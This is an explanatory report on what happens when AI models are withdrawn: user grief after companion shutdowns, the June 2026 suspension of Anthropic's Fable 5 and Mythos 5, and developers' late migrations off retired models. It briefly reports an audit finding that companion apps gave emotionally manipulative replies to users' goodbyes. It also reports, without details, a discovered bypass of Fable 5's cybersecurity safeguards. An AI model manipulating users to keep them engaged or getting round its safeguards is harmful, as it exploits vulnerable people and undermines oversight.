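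- *Relational discontinuity* is high if the change removes or substantially restricts something that users relied on to keep the relationship going (22 events). Withdrawing GPT-4o counted as high, while the April 2025 update that made it more flattering counted as low.
- *Population vulnerability* is high if the change directly affects a group such as children or people using a mental-health chatbot (9 events).
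- *Communication deficit* is high if users had no adequate information beforehand about what would change and when (20 events).
- *Transition-support deficit* is high if the company offered no concrete help, such as data export, access to the old version, refunds or a farewell conversation (22 events).

The study analysed 19 of the events, those with a clear date and a busy enough forum. It drew on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 44 communities, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software classifiers labelled every post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal expression and loneliness. The researchers used a word list to score the language of grief for how positive and how emotionally intense it was.

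The study uses an interrupted time-series model, which estimates the trend in each measure before the change, how far the measure jumped on the day, and whether its slope was different afterwards. To allow for outside events, the model includes the same measures from three forums that the change did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. It fits all 19 events together, so the estimates for events with noisy data draw partly on the others. It treats the size of each event's jump as the sum of an average jump, an adjustment for each risk factor, and a remainder specific to that event. Because some companies gave notice without support and others gave support without notice, the model can in principle separate the effects of notice and support.

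The first three rows show the immediate percentage increase after a disruption with average risk. The other rows show how much larger that increase was when a risk factor was high.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disruption | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Average disruption | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Average disruption | Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
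| High relational discontinuity | Suicidal expression | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| High relational discontinuity | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| High relational discontinuity | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
| High relational discontinuity | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| No transition support | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
| No transition support | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

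These are changes in odds, and the underlying rates may be low. If a hypothetical 2% of a forum's posts showed suicidal expression before an average disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

The intervals are wide, and four of the nine include zero. Do and colleagues reported an effect when they were fairly confident of its direction, using a rule under which they expected at most one in twenty of the reported effects to have the wrong sign. That standard is looser than requiring each interval to exclude zero. The results for loneliness and for the link between relational discontinuity and suicidal expression meet both standards.

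The extra loneliness after unsupported changes shrank by about 3.8% a day, and at that rate it would be gone in ten or eleven days. Do and colleagues found no comparable decline in the extra suicidal expression after changes that broke a relationship. This result is more worrying, although two weeks is a short time in which to detect a decline.

### Did notice help?

Poor communication made no detectable difference to the immediate jump in any of the seven measures. Its only apparent effect came later, when the odds of depression rose by an extra 1.4% a day (−0.2% to +3.2%) after poorly explained changes. Missing support, by contrast, was associated with more loneliness from the start. Taken at face value, these results mean that a company should work on export tools and access to the old version before it refines the announcement.

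The study's design gives good reasons for some doubt about its finding on notice. With 19 events and four risk factors, a real benefit of notice could easily go undetected. The ratings are also coarse. Soulmate's single week of notice counted as adequate communication, so the comparison was often between a little notice and none. OpenMoxie counted as support even for parents who couldn't use it. The study's model also gives each event only one date, so if users were already upset when they read an announcement, it can't separate that reaction from their reaction to the loss itself.

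One experiment found more benefit from giving notice. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion and then ended the interaction, suddenly for some and with a warning for others. Those who were warned felt significantly less loss, and the difference was clearest for sadness. The warning helped strongly attached participants about twice as much as the rest (standardized effects of −1.55 and −0.81).

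Because the experimenters controlled who got a warning, the difference is easier to interpret than anything from Reddit. But effects this large in a study of 26 people usually shrink when someone repeats it with more. Losing a companion in an experiment is also very different from losing one after two years of nightly conversation. The study by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to think that a warning makes the moment of parting easier, but it can't show whether a month's warning is better than a week's, which a company planning a shutdown needs to know.

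China may eventually provide a better test. On July 15, 2026, new rules took effect there against AI services that "induce emotional dependence", and two large chatbots dropped their companion features the same day. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, Alibaba shut down Qwen's feature immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Comparing the two groups could show whether those three months reduced the harm to users, if the comparison accounted for differences between the apps' users.

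### Upset forums and ill people

Do and colleagues used classifiers trained on posts from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. The classifiers detect whether a post resembles the posts there, so a match is not a diagnosis of the writer. They were about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms when what they detect is rare. For example, they might mistakenly flag a post that says "They killed her and I can't go on with this app."

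De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts about Replika that an automatic count had linked to serious mental-health effects. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, and in nearly all of those, the user blamed the changes to Replika. The distress was real for some people, but the automatic count was a poor guide to how many.

Measures of positive emotion are also hard to interpret. Do and colleagues found that grief language was more positive after changes that broke a relationship, which seems backwards. Joyful posts also increased on the Replika forums, and De Freitas and colleagues traced them mainly to jokes, irony, nostalgia and declarations of loyalty. People remembering a lost companion fondly may have produced the same pattern elsewhere.

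A forum's average distress can also rise without any member getting worse. As with the #keep4o posts, contented users have less reason to write, and some new members join only to complain. Do and colleagues can't rule this out because they measured the community's daily average and did not follow individuals. Also, unless a change cut off access completely, they included it only if users had reacted badly in public. The study therefore estimates how much distress followed changes that were mostly already known to be unpopular.

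Still, the Reddit studies and Banks's written answers have different weaknesses, and both indicate that many users grieved. They don't show how much lasting illness followed. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and reached only tentative conclusions. They found that users' accounts resemble grief after a breakup, but that research has not established dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder.

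### Could losing a companion do some people good?

People often feel terrible after leaving a bad relationship but are glad a year later that they left. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day might see more friends once it is gone. If so, a two-week study would record the distress but end too early to detect the benefit.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potential harm, because nothing in the product ends an unhealthy relationship. Some apps also make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) audited leading companion apps and found emotionally manipulative replies to more than a third of users' goodbyes. Research on companions in general is mixed. Some experiments found that they reduce loneliness, while a longer one linked heavier chatbot use to more loneliness and less contact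 with people.

Losing access to an AI companion does not necessarily end a user's attachment to it. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, so she seems like someone who might benefit from a shutdown. But when it came, she moved her data to the sister app, paid for another copy on a different platform, and said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

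In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) found a similar pattern among 114 accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Accounts that wrote about Doubao characters in the most relational terms before the shutdown, such as by saying farewell or recalling a shared history, were also more likely to write afterwards about saving records or rebuilding the character. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of relational posts, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding went up by about half. These posts don't show whether users actually adopted a replacement, and the accounts were unusually active. Even so, a ban on one app may send its most attached users to another, which may have weaker safeguards.

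Suddenly losing an AI companion may also be most dangerous for the people with the strongest reason to stop using it. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental-health apps, warns that withdrawal could pose a more extreme risk in rare cases such as delusional attachment.

Almost none of the follow-up needed to settle the question has been done. Ling and Zou tracked posts for 12 days after the shutdown, Do and colleagues for 14, and De Freitas and colleagues for just under a month. None measured users' friendships, sleep or health. Character.AI's ban cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so researchers have a good opportunity to compare them a year after the ban, though some of the 17-year-olds will have lied about their age.

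### Designing an ending

When a company has to withdraw a companion, it can at least plan how. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied discussions in five Reddit communities about the end of relationships with AI companions, and found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. This may be partly because people leave when they are ready. Leaving by choice can still hurt. One married man who uninstalled his app for the sake of his family wrote that he felt "broken".

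They also found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion. This complicates the case for letting users return to an old version, an option that reduced mourning when people imagined their companion turning cold. The two findings are consistent if a real way back helps but a vague hope of one does harm. In that case, a company that has decided to close a service for good should say so plainly, and one that may restore it should give a date for the decision.

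Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for designing companions: endings should be explicit, endings should direct users towards rebuilding their lives, role-play should be clearly marked as fiction, and users should come away better able to relate to other people. One of their mock-ups is a small, cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the first day. The idea addresses the lack of a natural endpoint, but it is a prototype for discussion, and a company that earns money from monthly subscriptions has little incentive to build it. They report that no major companion platform had yet designed a deliberate ending.

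## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models that had been available for three days. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and Fable 5, the public one, stayed off for 19 days. Most of its users had a close substitute, unlike users of Replika and Soulmate. The suspension also created a natural experiment on programmers, who seem to have lost little finished work. There is much less evidence about security teams and about firms outside the United States.

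### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that search software for security flaws to fix.

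Early on Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic left them running. At 5:21pm it received an export-control order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

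Users who happened to be online that evening had about an hour's notice. In the blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's announcement and noted that Fable 5 still worked at 9:01pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59pm the request failed with an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8.

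Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

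In the meantime, customers had little information to help them decide whether to migrate. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that prediction markets put the chance of a return before July 1 at about 70%. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, made the decision harder by falsely reporting that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 with nationality checks. It later retracted the story.

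### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too

Export controls usually apply to goods such as computer chips. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first one aimed at particular AI models. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. US rules can treat giving such a person access to a controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It also had to block access for people such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle, and for its own foreign employees.

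Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. An email address and a credit card don't reveal anyone's citizenship. Checking is even harder through the API, where a request identifies the customer's account and not the person typing. If a Chicago firm uses Fable 5 to run an online shop's help window, the firm doesn't know the visitors' citizenship, and Anthropic doesn't know who they are at all. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control every internal tool or automated agent that passed text to a restricted model.

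Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic had no time to ask business customers to vouch for their users. With a few weeks' warning, this could have let some American companies keep Fable 5, although it would have been expensive and would not have worked for most personal accounts. Vetting a short list of organizations is much easier, which may help explain why Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5.

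### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also said that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough.

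Officials were also concerned about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that an organization there had gained access to Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which one or how. An organization with access might have tried to copy the model's abilities as well as use them.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. It argued that no provider can prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

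How much harm the suspension prevented depends on what Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do what Amazon's report described. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also saw Amazon's findings and judged that they concerned defensive work. On this evidence, leaving Fable 5 running while Anthropic fixed the bypass would probably have added little danger. Chinese access to Mythos would have been more serious, but it is a less direct reason for withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

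Officials did not have Anthropic's tests on June 12, but they knew that in April the company had restricted an early version of Mythos because its skill at finding security flaws made a wide release too risky. That made it hard to dismiss a gap in the safeguards on a public version of the same technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

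Before restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users still had a minor inconvenience after the suspension ended.

### What programmers lost

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to measure how much Fable 5 had helped programmers. The study uses data from GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it into the project is called merging. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line to a change naming the model that helped write it. When that line also appears in the pull request's public description, researchers can see which model the programmer used.

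Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and did not appear to use Fable 5. Hua measured the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

The Fable 5 users stopped using it almost completely. It appeared in 82.3% of their pull requests while it was available. During the suspension, it appeared in 0.9% and Opus 4.8 appeared in 74.6%. The few exceptions may have been changes written before the shutdown and submitted later.

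The analysis is a difference-in-differences with two comparisons, because access both ended and returned. Let β₁ be how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was before the suspension than during it, after subtracting the same change among the controls. Let β₃ be the same measure for the two weeks after access returned, again compared with the suspension. Hua's main estimate is their average, (β₁ + β₃) / 2. An upward or downward drift over time will push β₁ and β₃ in opposite directions, so averaging them helps cancel it out. The analysis also adjusts for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected everyone on a particular day.

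In the main result, the share of pull requests that developers merged was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, but the interval includes zero. The table shows this estimate and the most informative checks on it.

| Comparison | Difference in merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, compared with suspended | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Same, scaled to pull requests that used Fable 5 | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |
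| Same as the first row, counting each developer equally | +3.7 | −5.5 to +12.9 |
| All their pull requests, counting each developer equally | +3.6 | +0.1 to +7.1 |
| Merged within one hour instead of seven days | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Before the launch, compared with the suspension | −2.6 | −6.2 to +1.1 |

The first row weights every pull request equally, so developers who open hundreds dominate it. Weighting each developer equally gives larger estimates, one of which is just distinguishable from zero. A typical user may therefore have lost more than the headline figure implies, perhaps three or four merged pull requests per hundred. But Hua ran many checks, so one could easily be statistically significant by chance.

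The last row is a test of the method. Nobody had Fable 5 in either of those periods, so the difference should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, which is larger than the effect the study set out to measure. The interval includes zero, so this may be noise, but a gap of that size means we can learn very little from a difference of one or two points. The data are evidence against a large effect on merging. Hua also looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers chose to move to a newer Claude model, and the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

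The Fable 5 users did not produce less, either. Each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. These figures have no reliable comparison group, because Hua's sampling method made the control developers' activity appear to fall.

### What the merge rate leaves out

Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already merged about 93% of their pull requests, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests more closely and found that the developer who opened the pull request had merged it in 95% of cases, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges happened within half an hour. A merge therefore shows only that the person who made the change was satisfied with it. If a developer needed three attempts with Opus 4.8 for a job that Fable 5 would have finished in one, they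 would look just as productive in the data.

Hua also left the first weekend out of the study, with good reason, because pull requests from those days could contain code written with Fable 5. But the first hours of a sudden shutdown are usually the most disruptive, and by Monday many users would have finished switching.

Three days is also too short for people to become dependent on a model. The 297 developers were enthusiasts who tried Fable 5 in its first days, and most presumably went back to the model they had been using the week before. Nobody had spent months adjusting prompts to Fable 5. By contrast, GPT-4o had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI first withdrew it.

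Opus 4.8 was also unusually close in ability to Fable 5, the model it replaced. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua suspects this gap made so little difference because programmers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model could already handle. If so, people who used Fable 5 for harder problems lost more than the average user, but they were too few to change the average.

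### Why so few pull requests named Fable 5 afterwards

After the return, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. Several factors other than a loss of trust could explain this. Until July 7, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay extra. Anthropic had released a new model, Sonnet 5, on June 30. The two weeks also included the July 4 holiday, and the new filter sent more coding requests to Opus 4.8.

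The figure is also low partly because more than a quarter of the group's pull requests in those weeks came from one developer, whose standard footer credited Claude without naming a model. Excluding those pull requests would raise Fable 5's share to about 37%. That is still less than half the earlier level, but the earlier level came from the product's first three days, when people were trying it on all kinds of work.

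### Security teams that used Mythos 5

Security teams had more to lose than ordinary programmers. They wanted Mythos 5 for finding flaws, which Anthropic said it did better than any other model, so Opus 4.8 was a poor replacement. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, learned on the Friday that they would lose the model. The shutdown was also awkward for the armed forces, which had banned most Anthropic products but made an exception for Mythos, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

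The losses were smaller than they first appeared, because an earlier version called Mythos Preview kept running for some users. Anthropic had given it to roughly 200 organizations. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The NSA may also have had access to earlier versions. The organizations with the preview had built their working methods around it since April and had used Mythos 5 for three days at most, so those that kept the preview kept most of what they relied on.

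Organizations outside the United States did worse. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. It did not yet depend on the model, so it lost a planned improvement in its defences rather than an existing one. TechPlay's *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, had also lost access. This claim is less certain than the others because TechPlay is a minor site and named no source for it.

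Two days after the shutdown, security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 people, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, signed it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers probably had models almost as powerful and would ignore any restriction.

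The argument is plausible, but it assumes that these models help defenders more than attackers. The government feared the opposite about Fable 5, because the ability to find flaws is useful for both repairing and exploiting them. The signatories were also issuing a warning, and after two days they had no results to report. Reporting from June shows who lost access, but not whether any flaw went unrepaired or any attack succeeded as a result. To find out, Anthropic and its partners would have to compare how many serious flaws they found and fixed each week before, during and after the suspension.

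The delay could have mattered even if nobody ever traces a break-in to it. A team that finds a flaw two weeks late leaves it open for two more weeks. The delay does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw in that time, and the victim may then never learn that a model could have caught it.

### Reports that do not hold up

Senator Mark Warner said on June 11 that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos got into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Social media users turned this into a story about a breach. On June 21, Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who had quoted Warner, said that the quotation was accurate but that the versions in circulation had lost crucial context, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported. The exaggeration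 makes the suspension look easier to defend, because an attack on the government is a much stronger reason to shut down a model than a narrow bypass.

Reports about who lost Mythos also conflict, sometimes within one article. IBTimes UK reported in a headline that 200 "elite firms" had kept their access, and in the line beneath it that Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan were scrambling after losing theirs. Both could be partly true, since a company could lose Mythos 5 and keep the preview.

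Some users complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse. They may have noticed the new filter, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but their complaints are not proof that the model itself had changed.

Some September reports that Anthropic's models had been cut off in Europe appear to retell the June suspension. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters article about the company's share prospectus that Business Standard published on October 2, mentions only the June controls and adds that the government could take similar action in future. Anthropic would have had good reason to tell prospective investors about a second cut-off, so the September reports are weak evidence that one took place.

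### Trust in American providers

Foreign customers lost and regained Fable 5 at the same time as American ones. But they learned from the order that a government they could not vote for could end their access to a commercial product within hours, without fully explaining why. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

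The risk continued after July 1. Anthropic had promised to look for security problems, work with the government on rules for its future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke those promises or if circumstances changed, neither of which a foreign customer can control.

Moving to another American provider would not remove the risk. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The order was also at odds with Washington's trade policy. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that President Trump had created a programme in 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies.

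Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might switch to domestic models, and added that China had its own while Europe had no real equivalent. European firms can still run open models, including Chinese ones, on their own machines. Many businesses were already switching to open models because they were cheaper, so a rise in their use after June would not by itself show that the suspension had caused customers to switch.

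There is little sign so far of customers leaving Anthropic. The best clue comes from Hua's developers. About 7% of their pull requests credited Claude during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5 came out, and 8% did after it returned. This suggests that they did not abandon Claude, but most of their pull requests credit no tool, so some could have moved part of their work to a competitor without it showing in the data. They are also individual programmers, who can change tools in an afternoon, while a bank or a hospital might take a year to change provider. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer contracts and sector rules before switching even to another Anthropic model.

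Anthropic's finances don't settle the question either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that actions like the June order could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers and investors, but companies list every risk they can think of there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, just after the suspension, but new models from competitors or a shortage of computing capacity could also have caused the slowdown. After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, because it expected regulators to want to examine extra disclosures, not because it expected customers to lose interest.

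Large customers usually sign contracts for a year or more, so those who decided in June 2026 to rely less on American models may not be able to do so until 2027. A better test would compare renewals by foreign customers with renewals by American ones, who lost the same model for the same 19 days but have less reason to fear that their own government will single them out.

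## Retired models inside other companies' software

Fable 5 vanished within hours, but providers announce most shutdowns weeks or months ahead. Software that depends on the models often breaks anyway. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimated that 82% of open-source projects' moves off retired models came after the shutdown. The repair is usually small, often a few lines of code. Checking whether the new model works as well as the old one takes much longer, and few developers seem to do it.

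### What happens when the model stops answering

Suppose a small company sells an app that uses an AI model to sort online shops' emails into complaints, refund requests and questions. After the provider retires the model, the app still sends each email to the provider with the old model's name, but it gets back an error instead of an answer. Anthropic's API returns error code 404, which browsers also show for a missing web page.

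How soon the shops notice a problem depends on how the company's programmers handled errors. If the app displays them, the shops complain and the company learns about the problem that day. But programmers often write code that responds to an error by using a harmless default, so that a brief network fault doesn't bring down the whole app. After the model is retired, that code runs every time. The app may file every email under "questions", and days may pass before a shop notices that no refund requests are being filed.

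Once somebody finds the cause, they replace the old model's name with the new one. The request may then fail again because the new model rejects a setting that the old one accepted. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 lets developers on older versions of Anthropic's API change the temperature setting, but its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, returns an error if they try.

Once the software is working again with a new model, the company still has to retest its prompts. The old model may have replied "refund" where the new one replies "This is a refund request", and the code that reads the reply may recognize only the single word. The new model may also differ in which emails it classifies as questions and which as complaints. The company can check for these differences by comparing both models' answers to a few hundred emails, but only if it runs the old model before the shutdown or has kept its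 answers.

### How much notice providers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic promise minimum notice periods for their models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* instead gives the earliest date each stable model might shut down, about a year after its release. Google sets the exact date later. The table also includes Google's minimum notice period for preview models, which Kim reports.

| Provider | Type of model | Shortest notice |
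|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |
| Google | Stable | No fixed minimum, but an "earliest" date from the start |
| Google | Preview | 2 weeks |

OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The policy does not define those concerns, so customers can't tell in advance what would count. In August 2026 OpenAI promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by mid-November. Anthropic's schedule has no stated safety exception. Even so, Fable 5 users got about an hour's notice in June because of a government order, which can end access regardless of the schedule.

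Providers sometimes give less notice than their policies suggest. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that two snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, along with GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of both models. These look like generally available models, which should get six months' notice, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it gave three. According to the AI vendor ModelsLab, Google gave developers eleven days to stop using a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026.

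Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice before retiring a model, and it kept to that for the models it retired in July 2025. Since August 2025 it has usually given about two months. Longer notice costs a provider money because more models stay available at once, and Anthropic says the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to how many it keeps available.

The emailed notice may also never reach anyone who can change the code. Kim points out that the account may belong to a contractor who has moved on, and several developers in Kim's data first learned of a retirement through a 404 error. OpenAI has added shutdown dates to the list of models that its API returns, so a program can check for upcoming retirements itself.

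### How late developers move

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) whose messages mentioned moving off a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine moves. Many of the others just updated a list of models.

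These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after, which made developers look more punctual than they were. Correcting for this raised the share of late moves from 72% to 82% (95% interval 79% to 84%). Developers of popular projects were no more punctual than those of obscure ones.

The median move came 39 days after the shutdown. That figure includes developers who moved early, so the late ones typically took longer. Only 9% of the late developers moved within a week, 27% within a month, and just over half within three months.

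Their applications were not necessarily broken all that time, since some developers had probably stopped using the model long before they deleted its name. Among the late moves in the sample, the readers classed 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of anything breaking, and 14% as tidying up. If 82% of moves were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all moves repaired a live product after the shutdown. The true share could be higher, because a short commit message may leave out what went wrong.

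In 14 of the 180 genuine moves (8%), the software had hidden the failure. One app for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Others returned nothing, switched to a demonstration mode, or showed users an apology as if the model had written it. One developer found that the AI analysis in a live product had been failing for weeks. The 8% figure is probably too low, because a commit exists only if somebody noticed the failure and fixed it.

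Most projects were easy to fix once someone got around to it. The work required depended on what the developer had built around the model.

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Moved late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Looks up documents for the model to answer from | 7 | 155 | 58% |
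| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

These shares of projects that moved late are uncorrected, but they suggest that developers with the most work to do did not start much earlier. About 94% had to edit the program because they had written the model's name into the code instead of keeping it in a settings file. A few projects already sent their requests through software that makes it easier to swap models. They had less to rewrite than other projects of similar complexity, but 70% still moved late.

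Few developers left the provider that had retired their model. Of the commits that named a new model, only 8% switched to a different company, while another 16% added a second provider. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. The same figure also means that they lose few by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to change.

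Experience did not seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of moves were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. Fixes came sooner in the later retirements, at a median of 22 days after shutdown compared with 45 the first time. With so few projects, Kim can't rule out that the share of late moves fell by up to 13 percentage points.

All of these projects published their code, and many were probably hobbies. A bank with a team that tracks its suppliers may do better. But the data leave out developers who never repaired their software and those whose commit messages didn't name the old model.

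### Would longer notice help?

Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, had the highest share of late moves, at 89% after correction. OpenAI's Assistants API, which came with a year's notice, had about 14%. In Kim's logistic regression, longer notice was associated with lower odds of a late move. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.36 (standard error 0.09) after weighting for false matches.

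For example, if 89% of moves are late at 60 days' notice, the odds of a late move are 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1 to 1. With a coefficient of −1.36, tripling the notice to 180 days multiplies those odds by 3 to the power of −1.36, or about 0.22. The new odds are about 1.8 to 1, so the late share would fall to 1.8 / 2.8, or about 65%.

That is probably too optimistic about six months' notice. Pooling Kim's uncorrected figures for individual retirements by length of notice shows why.

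| Notice | What the provider retired | Moves | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six sets of Claude models | 1,756 | 86% |
| 179 to 183 days | Four sets of OpenAI models | 264 | 81% |
| 234 days | OpenAI's GPT-4o realtime preview | 105 | 71% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

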